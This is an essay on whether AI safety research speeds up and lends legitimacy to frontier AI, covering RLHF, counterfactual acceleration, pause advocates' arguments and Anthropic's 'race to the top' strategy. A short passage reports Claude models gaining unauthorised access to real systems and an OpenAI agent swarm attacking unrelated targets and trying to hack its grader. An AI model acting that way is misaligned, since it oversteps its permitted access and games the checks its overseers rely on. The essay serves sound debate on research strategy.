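# Does safety research legitimize and accelerate the technologies it aims to tame?

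## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm artificial intelligence can do. Some researchers work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Others study how models work inside, test them for dangerous behaviour, or build safeguards against misuse. For several years, people inside and outside the field have argued over whether this work also advances the technology it is meant to tame. People make similar arguments about car safety equipment, which may lead people to drive faster, and solar geoengineering, which would reflect some sunlight away from Earth to cool it.

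In AI, the argument is mostly about a few frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models and sell access to them. These companies also do much of the safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes such a company as dividing one supply of computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and making models less likely to cause harm. Gan adds that an outsider would struggle to tell safety work from work on capabilities (what an AI system can do, whether or not it is safe), and that even honest safety work can advance capabilities.

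### A safety method that sold

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down what a backflip is. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The program worked out which scoring rule would best explain those choices, practised to raise its score, and showed the person new pairs where its scoring was uncertain. The training needed about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. The motive was safety, because goals that people write by hand tend to leave something out, and a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal can behave dangerously.

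The method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asked. Contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and GPT-3 was trained to produce answers that the second model scored highly. Raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Tuning the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computation originally used to train GPT-3.

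This was a safety result, since the tuned models made things up about half as often on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. It was also a very good result for the product. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the work OpenAI's customers brought, spending more on alignment was at that point more cost-effective than training a larger model. They also warned that a model that follows intentions better is easier to misuse, and when they asked for toxic text, the tuned models produced more of it than GPT-3 did. It is hard to see how anyone could have released the safety improvement without also releasing the commercial one.

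### Two charges

Critics often accuse safety research of both accelerating and legitimizing AI. Research accelerates AI if it causes AI to be developed or used sooner than it otherwise would have been. It legitimizes AI if it makes building or using AI seem more acceptable to the public, officials, investors or recruits.

Safety research can accelerate a technology without legitimizing it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a company tunes a coding assistant with RLHF and tells nobody. Customers get more done and their payments fund the next model, but no one changes their mind about whether such systems should exist.

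An example of the reverse is presenting ordinary capability gains as safety gains, which *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) warns about. Suppose a company trains a larger model that it had planned all along. The model scores higher on a "safety" benchmark simply because larger models do, and the company announces progress on safety. The announcement reassures officials but doesn't change the model's release date. Officials might later drop a rule that would have slowed the company down because they feel reassured, but that further effect needs separate evidence.

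### Five routes

The most direct route to acceleration is technical spillover, where work done for safety makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues partly tested this by scoring 26 chat models on general capabilities, using a dozen standard tests, and checking how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 percent; they count anything under 40 as low. More capable models therefore tend to score higher on this kind of alignment, but the correlation does not show whether alignment work causes the capability. Testing that requires comparing the same model before and after a safety technique. A gain on tasks the technique was not aimed at would be evidence of spillover, and a loss, which researchers call an alignment tax, would be evidence against it. Ouyang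 and colleagues found such losses on several public tests and removed most of them by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in.

A model can also become more valuable without gaining new abilities, if people find it easier to get what they want from it. If this commercial route exists, customers should pay more for the safer of two equally able models, and the company should spend the proceeds on a stronger one. The case for this route is weaker if customers choose the unsafe version when they can, or if a model trained with a cheap substitute for the safety method would have sold as well. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 essay by Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, made the second objection about ChatGPT. The commenter thought that training it simply to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

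Safety work may also lead people to build or release a technology they would otherwise have held back, by lowering the risk they see. Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques "may not always reduce existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or something as final. Company records that link a bolder release to a new safeguard would be evidence for this effect. If release dates stay the same whether the safety findings are good or bad, that would be evidence against it.

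Safety research may give a company a reputation that wins it customers, recruits and the patience of officials, all of which help it build faster. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) acknowledges that companies have some profit motive for safety if the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but expects fierce competition to distort that motive. Evidence of acceleration would include recruits who joined because of the safety work and would otherwise have stayed out of AI development, or lenient rules that lawmakers justify by a company's good record. If the same recruits would have gone to a rival, the company has gained but AI as a whole has not sped up. Safety research can also have the opposite effect, since exposing a danger gives officials a reason to regulate.

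The last route is the hardest to observe. When serious people spend money preparing for a technology, onlookers may conclude that it is coming regardless and stop asking whether anyone should build it. An experiment could test this by comparing people who read about safety preparations with people who read nothing. If the readers became surer that AGI will arrive and less willing to support a halt, the preparations would be having this effect. If they became more supportive of limits, the preparations would be working as a warning. Researchers can also come to see progress as inevitable. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues against the idea that work which advances capabilities hardly matters because others would soon do it anyway. If every alignment researcher reasons this way, the small accelerations add up.

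### Two ways of relaxing

"Moral hazard" and "risk compensation" are different, though people who write about lowered risk often use the terms interchangeably. "Moral hazard" comes from insurance, where a homeowner with a fire policy may grow careless about smoking in bed because the insurer will pay for the damage. More broadly, it means taking less care because one expects something else to limit or absorb the harm. Risk compensation means acting more riskily because a safeguard has made each act safer, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car in front more closely. That driver still bears the consequences of a crash, but gives up some of the added safety to go faster.

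A lawmaker who drops a licensing bill because she expects alignment researchers to solve the problem is an example of moral hazard, while a company that releases a stronger model because its monitoring has improved is compensating. The distinction affects how much harm can result. A driver who compensates for a safety feature could still be hurt in a crash, and so has a reason to keep part of the safety gain. That restraint is weaker where other people absorb most of the harm, so a company whose model could injure millions of strangers has less reason to hold back than the driver does, even when it is only compensating.

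### Compared with what?

Both charges are about what the research changed, so both need a comparison with a world in which nobody did the research or others did it later. Showing that a safety technique ended up in a successful product isn't enough.

The dispute over ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, shows why it matters how acceleration is measured. One commenter on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. The reply was that the public had been underestimating language models, that this gap would have closed "sooner or later", probably with the release of GPT-4, and that one could not treat the whole sum as extra. Another comment took $10 billion as an addition of 2 to 5 percent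 to total AI investment and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, while allowing that ChatGPT had sped things up in other ways. These are guesses, but they show that a sum that sounds enormous in dollars may be small when measured in time saved, which is the relevant measure of acceleration.

In its essay, Conjecture replies that progress compounds, so a small push now becomes a large one later. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind objected that this is not true of exponential growth. Suppose capability C grows as dC/dt = kC. A discovery that multiplies C by m brings every later milestone forward by ln(m)/k, the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. A doubling therefore saves one doubling time, however distant the milestone. If another group would have made the same discovery six months later, milestones beyond that point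 arrive when they would have anyway.

The histories can remain different if the early result attracted money or recruits during those six months, or led a rival to enter the race. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* fairly points out that before ChatGPT few people worked at the cutting edge and market pressure was light, so it was not safe to assume that someone else was about to find any given improvement. An honest estimate therefore needs to include how soon others would have found the result and which effects of its early arrival lasted.

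If RLHF would have arrived within a year anyway, its inventors deserve little of the blame for speeding up AI, and defenders of safety research can give them correspondingly little credit for making it safer.

The computing power used for safety research could instead serve customers or capability research. In Gan's model, if the chips would otherwise have served customers, and the safety research has no spillover, every capability still arrives on its original date. If they would otherwise have been used for capability research, the safety research slows the company down even before it produces any findings.

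### Why faster need not mean more harmful

If safety research makes AI arrive sooner, whether that is bad depends partly on the kind of danger AI poses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risk, which builds up as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risk, which comes with a single event such as the creation of the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Asteroids are a state risk because each century of exposure adds to the risk.

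*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how speed affects state risk and step risk. If δ(A) is the yearly danger at technology level A, and v(A) is the speed at which the world passes through that level, then cumulative state risk is ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA. Doubling the speed everywhere halves this total, because the world spends half as long at each dangerous level. A stage with a 1 percent yearly risk adds up to a risk of roughly 10 percent if it lasts ten years and 5 percent if it lasts five. For step risk, if each new technology carries a fixed probability of catastrophe, developing the technologies sooner doesn't change the total.

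The state-risk result holds only if everything that affects the danger speeds up together, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, protective policies and tools improve on a fixed timetable while the dangerous technology alone accelerates, and this eliminates what had been some chance of lasting survival. Safety research that spills over into capabilities also speeds up some factors more than others, but it advances both protection and the dangerous technology, and we cannot tell from the formula alone which effect is larger.

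*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to fear the worse outcome. Safety researchers learn by working with current systems, so if AI advances twice as fast, they have half as long with each generation. In Gan's model, slowing capability research spreads the same gains over more months. This adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives.

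Delay can also harm people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. On those assumptions, launching at once lengthens the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97 percent. That figure counts only people alive today and compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, many of his cases favour waiting, usually for less than ten years.

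## The case that safety research speeds up AI and excuses building it

Some of the people who most want AI development to pause think safety research is one reason it hasn't. Several of them have done safety research themselves. They think much of the work now done in the name of safety helps companies build and sell stronger models but does little about the problem that makes stronger models dangerous.

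No single author sets out the whole argument. Assembled from its best parts, it runs like this:

1. At the present pace, companies will build AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to align it.
2. Most safety research fixes faults in current models and does little for that larger problem.
3. The fixes bring more powerful models forward, because they make models more useful or easier to sell.
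4. Safety research also makes the companies look responsible, which weakens the pressure to stop them.
5. If researchers withheld this work, AI development would slow down or meet more resistance.
6. Nobody should add to a risk of human extinction without an overwhelming reason.

The last of these claims is moral and the rest are empirical, so someone could accept the moral claim and still reject the conclusion because one of the empirical claims is wrong.

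### Too little time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now wants AI development to stop, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and MIRI began working on it. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. It now holds that AI companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone solves alignment, that the default result is human extinction, and that the only reasonable response is to stop until someone has solved alignment.

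If MIRI is right, time is scarcer than research. Supporters sometimes explain this with a toy example. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 are four 25-year projects that adding people can't shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Research that brings AGI forward by two years is then fatal, even if it completes all 900 years of shareable work. The argument depends on some part of alignment being slow work of this kind.

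Others think present methods may be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer itself concludes that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes the middle position that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Optimism like Garriga-Alonso's is hard to use in defence of safety research, because if current methods are enough, there is less need for new ones.

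### Fixes at no charge

A post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, called for stopping safety research altogether. It argued that researchers are still solving easy problems and that developers get the solutions for free. Customers want models that are predictable and do what people ask, so a researcher who publishes a way to make models behave like this saves companies some of that work. The post also warned that fixing the failures people understand leaves failures that nobody can understand or anticipate. A commenter objected that both kinds can exist at once, so fixing the familiar failures need not create the others.

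Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, makes a narrower argument about safety researchers who work inside DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He doubts that their search for general ways to contain AI models can ever catch up with the work of engineers at the same company, who are making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Meanwhile, the company can use whatever the safety researchers learn. Tools for inspecting and aligning a model help engineers turn it into a product, and research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building them.

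He adds that safety researchers can't count on staying in safety work. OpenAI partnered with Microsoft to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. When competition pushes a company to do such things, managers can order safety staff to do work they never signed up for, and the staff can comply or lose their jobs. In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), Remmelt also challenges the hope behind Anthropic's founding, a "race to the top" in which a careful company's success pushes its rivals to compete on safety. He argues that the early researchers instead chose courses of action that significantly sped up AI development.

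People who defend safety research often argue from headcount. Suppose more than ten people work on capabilities for each equally able person who works on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by less than 10 percent. If they instead stopped publishing and became half as productive as a result, safety work would slow by 50 percent. The argument is weak because it assumes that everyone's work counts equally. RLHF turned a text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted, so a few safety results may speed up capabilities far more than headcount suggests, though estimates of the effect vary widely.

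### Cover

Remmelt's other reason is safety-washing. He thinks looking serious about safety helps the companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. He also blames organisations outside the companies, above all 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good and lists jobs at AI companies.

Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied under Remmelt's post that working at these companies, even outside safety, can be the best step for some readers. Another reader asked him whether the recommendation made the companies look better, since 80,000 Hours is known for wanting to do good, and whether having safety-minded people inside outweighed that. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), 80,000 Hours wrote that events had made it more concerned about the companies, and its answer to the title question was "it's complicated".

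Evidence could show whether the halo exists and whether it changes what officials or recruits do, but Remmelt offers only examples of how companies present their research.

A more damaging version of the charge is that safety work conceals danger. In *Should safety researchers quit frontier labs* (2026), a forum debate, one participant suspected that the improvements between Sydney, Microsoft's erratic early Bing chatbot, and the final GPT-4 were only on the surface. He argued that commercial progress would have halted if alignment researchers had refused to keep patching such faults. Someone replied that the companies would have found less responsible people to do the patching, and would have taken the failures as a reason to spend more on making models look safe.

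The first participant then offered xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a comparison. It had few forward-thinking alignment researchers, suffered repeated public embarrassments, and attracted few users. This is weak evidence because xAI had other reasons to lack users. As the other side pointed out, it was neither first to market nor ahead on performance.

A member of OpenAI's alignment team replied more generally in the same debate that people should distrust any argument for making things worse now so that they will be better later, because those who try this usually only make things worse. Another participant objected that refusing to clean up after a reckless company, so that it faces the consequences, is different from causing an accident. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help the people an accident hurts, and nobody can control how large an accident will be.

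### The fossil fuel community

Friendly ties between safety researchers and AI developers can also make building AI seem acceptable. A blogger sympathetic to AI safety, writing when OpenAI was best known for GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, asked readers to imagine climate politics working the way AI safety did. Exxon and Shell would do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would do "fossil fuel safety", and they would all go to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get tired of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that two of the biggest AI safety teams were inside the two biggest companies advancing capabilities.

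He used the picture to ask why safety advocates didn't treat AI companies as enemies, though most of his answer defended staying friends. He argued that a shaming campaign would do the most harm to the companies that responded to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether people would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He stressed that the dates were made up, and granted that a delay of thirty years might change the answer.

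He also thought the movement would lose a lot by antagonizing the AI companies. The companies funded safety teams that did good work and had access to the latest models. AI researchers were generally neutral or friendly towards safety, but a fight might lead them to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might agree on a common policy for publishing dangerous results, or help to draft regulation. He called the case for turning against them "pretty slim". He was less happy about the alternative, because the AI policy specialists he asked about the plan tended to think somebody else was working on it.

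His reasons for cooperating hold only while the friendly companies are more careful than the companies trailing them, and Remmelt's examples of companies changing course under competition count against that. The comparison also understates how much safety research can help AI companies, since OpenAI built a safety technique into its main product, while Shell doesn't need Greenpeace's research to refine oil.

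People at the companies might prefer to compare AI with aircraft, since it seems natural for the company that builds a plane to also keep it from crashing. That comparison fits if engineers can learn to make AI safe as they build it. It doesn't fit if MIRI is right that they can't do so in time, because the companies would then be selling a technology they don't know how to make safe.

### Reasons for going faster

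In the cases so far, acceleration is a side effect. Conjecture's essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also attacks people who advance capabilities on purpose and say that this helps alignment. They usually argue that it reduces an overhang, the gap between what existing AI systems could do and what anyone has yet got them to do. Christiano had argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang. He thought people would underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

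Conjecture answers that closing an overhang and discovering a capability are the same thing. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets better answers from a model by having it write out its reasoning. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Once it was public, companies began training models to reason this way. Conjecture believes the delay drastically slowed progress, but gives no measurement.

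The commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind thought this missed the point. Christiano accepts that closing an overhang speeds up capabilities, but claims that it also has a benefit. Another commenter tried to specify when that benefit would clearly outweigh the harm. It would have to be almost certain that someone would close the overhang anyway, and closing it early would have to attract no extra money and teach researchers nothing that led to further advances. It is hard to think of a real discovery that meets those conditions.

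Conjecture would accept advancing capabilities only if the case for it were "overwhelming". Investors, journals and the press reward capabilities, so clever people will find reasons to pursue them faster than others find reasons to hold back. A single group can also go ahead without anyone else's consent. The commenter from DeepMind replied that the pressures he knew discouraged work on capabilities. He expected that many alignment researchers felt uneasy about contributing to a catastrophe, and that their peers admired safety work. The burden of proof also shouldn't fall on one side only, because withholding research that would lower the risk of extinction needs a justification too.

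Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing the most capable AI. By his account, people chose whichever ingredient of AI progress they wanted to speed up, such as algorithms or investment, and assumed that a shortage of something else would hold AI back later. Enough people reasoned this way, he says, that almost nothing was left to hold AI back.

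Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would help reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power he had presented as the danger.

Ngo sees the same problem with the excuse that someone else would do it. OpenAI researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". He expects the people who launched ChatGPT told themselves that someone else would launch something similar. But the most likely rivals were also researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and used the same excuse.

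This account relies on Ngo's memory and on his reading of other people's motives, which outsiders can't check. He also concedes points that limit it. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, and he rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, because he thinks she gives too little weight to the steady improvement of computer chips. His main conclusion is that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't be trusted with great power.

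One reply to Ngo's essay describes how withholding ideas can hurt a research group. In early 2023, ACS discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think in and ways to make them better at acting on their own. Its members saw that these ideas would advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and continued working on theory. The group then had trouble keeping people and finding funding. This is a single case, but it supports Conjecture's suspicion that the field rewards those who publish.

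### What the groups that want a halt say

Groups that campaign for a halt agree that the companies should stop, but they disagree about safety research. In its public position statement, MIRI says that alignment research is too slow, but doesn't accuse the researchers of giving anyone an excuse to keep building AI. Joe Rogero, of MIRI's communications team, went further in a June 2025 piece on MIRI's website. He advised against ever taking a job at a frontier company, because most of the safety work done there "enables or excuses continued scaling", that is, building ever larger models.

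PauseAI US, which lobbies Congress for a treaty halting frontier AI, told volunteers at a conference in Washington in 2026 that it refuses to work with AI companies because it considers insiders too vulnerable to capture by the industry, but that it will "cautiously support some technical safety work" (Rogero, 2026, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*). Rogero understood the group to be cautious because some safety work is capabilities work under another name, and some depends so heavily on the companies for models and computing power that they can steer it.

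Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, is less accommodating. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after a pause, once outside regulators have real power. Interviewed by Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she accused respected figures in AI safety of selling out.

Rogero, speaking for himself, supports many kinds of alignment research and thinks that much of interpretability, the study of how models work inside, advances capabilities very little. But he opposes attempts to automate AI research: "The faster you build it, the sooner you die." Ngo, in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), likewise calls building automated alignment researchers a mistake that the field is still making. An automated alignment researcher would need much the same skills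 as a system that improves capabilities.

The groups also differ over how to respond when a company sounds cautious. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) treated this as an opportunity and urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* was more suspicious of such statements. It described how OpenAI had called for regulation in 2023 and warned against it by 2025, giving each audience something to welcome without committing to change course. Both groups could be right, since the same statement can reassure one official while campaigners quote it to another.

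It remains unclear whether refusing to do safety research would slow AI development. In Rogero's account of the conference, a critic called PauseAI's lukewarm support for safety work "insane". The critic argued that only an international agreement could stop AGI, and that worried people leaving the field would not bring one closer. Many researchers see no danger and would carry on, helped by ever cheaper computing. A commenter on Remmelt's post made a similar point about jobs, arguing that the company would hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety, and the safety-washing would continue.

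Remmelt replies that this treats the choice as one person's, when what matters is whether a whole community withdraws its endorsement. He argues that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the companies and explained why, many more people would see a need to restrict them. He wrote, "I'd rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs". His argument assumes that respectability helps the companies more than competent safety staff help everyone else.

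## The case that safety research lowers risk even when it helps developers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company influences its rivals more when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record shows that its influence has been worth the acceleration.

People who defend safety research at AI companies mostly accept this kind of trade. They believe that powerful AI will arrive even if one company drops out, and that its danger will depend on how people build it. They think researchers need the strongest models to learn how to build it well, and that competing companies will most readily adopt lessons that also improve their products. On this view, a safety technique can make powerful AI arrive some months earlier and still leave everyone safer.

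### If one company dropped out

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, joined Anthropic in 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that its medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. The only good reason he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

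That reason requires only that development would continue at much the same pace without one careful company, not that AI be unstoppable. Carlsmith feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one, though he warns that the comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. He is also less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

The defence also assumes that careful developers can lower the risk. Amodei says the chance of disaster depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, what safeguards they add, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

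His best example is Mythos, a class of Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic first had these models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards. In the meantime, it shared them only with selected organisations, which were to use them for defending against cyberattacks. Amodei believes Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay therefore gave defenders a short head start, which a company far behind the leaders could not have given them.

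### Learning from the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* is the usual source for the argument that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic expected larger models to behave in ways nobody had predicted, so it wanted to test safety ideas on those models.

The events of 2026 support this. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a worse case at OpenAI, where a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody could have found this problem by studying GPT-3, which could only continue text.

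Strong models may also do some of the research. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* that if adequate safeguards exist for the most powerful systems, it will probably be because AI had greatly sped up safety research. Ngo and Rogero oppose this kind of automation.

The argument shows that some safety researchers need access to the strongest models, but not that they need to build them. Anthropic has let selected outside researchers use Claude since 2022, before it was on sale, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Outsiders can usually study only what the company shows them, and they can't retrain a frontier model to test a new method. But Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race and publish alignment research for everyone, which would make little sense if only frontier developers could do useful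 research.

### Why usefulness can be an advantage

Critics of RLHF complain that it made language models easier to sell, but defenders can answer that companies adopted it for that reason. It was cheap and users liked the results, so companies had no commercial reason to leave it out. Christiano still thinks the research did more good than harm.

A made-up example shows how much adoption can matter. Suppose one method halves the risk from any model that uses it, but makes the model slow and annoying, so only one company in ten adopts it. Another method cuts the risk by only a fifth but improves the product, and nine in ten adopt it. If every company poses the same risk, the first method lowers the total by 5 percent and the second by 18 percent. The second method may also lead to stronger models sooner or to wider use, but these effects would have to raise the remaining risk by about 16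 percent to cancel its advantage.

But customers pay only for safety they notice. They can tell when a chatbot ignores their instructions, but few will ever notice that a safeguard against biological weapons has prevented an attack. Amodei says Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. Someone therefore has to give companies another reason to adopt safety methods that cost them sales.

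### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei's answer is the "race to the top." He means that a careful company can use competition to change how its rivals behave, not that it should hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

The company first has to show that it can be careful and still succeed. Its safety practices then attract engineers and some customers, and rivals copy the practices to avoid losing these people. Once most of the industry follows them, lawmakers can require them of every company, including those that never cared about them.

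If the first step is right, a careful company should be able to stay near the frontier despite the disadvantages of caution, as Anthropic has. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. But Anthropic also sells a popular coding tool, so its success doesn't show that caution helped. To stay near the frontier, it has also behaved much like other developers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. In November 2026, one group estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group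 says* (ABC News, 2026).

If the second step is right, less careful companies will lose recruits and customers, and will learn why. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is the most specific evidence that the mechanism works, but it comes from the man whose strategy it supports, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect, but the rivals that advertise their looser biological safeguards must think some customers want less caution.

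Rivals should then adopt a practice after the leader does, copy recognisable details, and do so before any law makes them. If the last step is right, laws will later require what the better companies already do, and the careful company will support those laws. California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks, fits this prediction well. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing it and argued for a stronger version. He also lists this among the decisions that hurt the company commercially, because AI regulation was unpopular at the time.

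A company with enough influence to get rules written can also use it to get weaker ones, and Anthropic's later record is more mixed. It shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin thought the bill would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz found it stronger than an earlier proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better.

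### What rivals have copied

Published safety frameworks are the clearest case. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first of its kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy set out which safeguards the company would need once its models had particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to Blockchain News's summary of Anthropic's 2026 review of the policy, the company counts these later frameworks as a success.

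Anthropic followed others in publishing reports on individual models. Google researchers proposed short reports called model cards in 2018, and OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's dangers in March 2023, four months before Anthropic's first model card. Anthropic has since added Risk Reports, which analyse the dangers its models pose. GovAI hopes other companies will copy these, though it notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

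Outside evaluation may provide a better test. In September 2026 Anthropic promised, without waiting for its rivals, to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. By November it had begun working with some, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If other companies now admit evaluators, it will be hard to tell whether they are following Anthropic's example or the accord's recommendation.

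Other companies also influence Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks, and within hours OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on AI development. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had already proposed a common measure of capabilities on 22 November, and that Amodei acknowledges in a footnote to his essay that OpenAI began assessing the risks of internal training and deployment that summer. OpenAI's proposal may therefore not be the quick copying it resembles. If several companies take turns at leading, the race to the top may be real but depend less on Anthropic than Amodei suggests.

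### Copying or shared pressure

Dubach suggests that the companies may instead have developed their similar frameworks in parallel under the same regulatory pressure. The dates are consistent with this. In autumn 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit that November, so OpenAI's framework followed both Anthropic's example and an official request. DeepMind's appeared days before a second summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. METR, a group that tests AI models, was also urging companies to adopt such policies when Anthropic published its own.

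Both explanations could be partly true, since officials may have found it easier to ask for frameworks once one company had published one. Better evidence would come from comparing companies that face the same laws but compete with Anthropic to different degrees. If Amodei is right, the companies that lose the most recruits to Anthropic should adopt its practices first. If the pressure comes from governments, adoption should follow legal deadlines, regardless of which companies are losing recruits. Internal messages from the time a rival decided to write its framework would be even better evidence.

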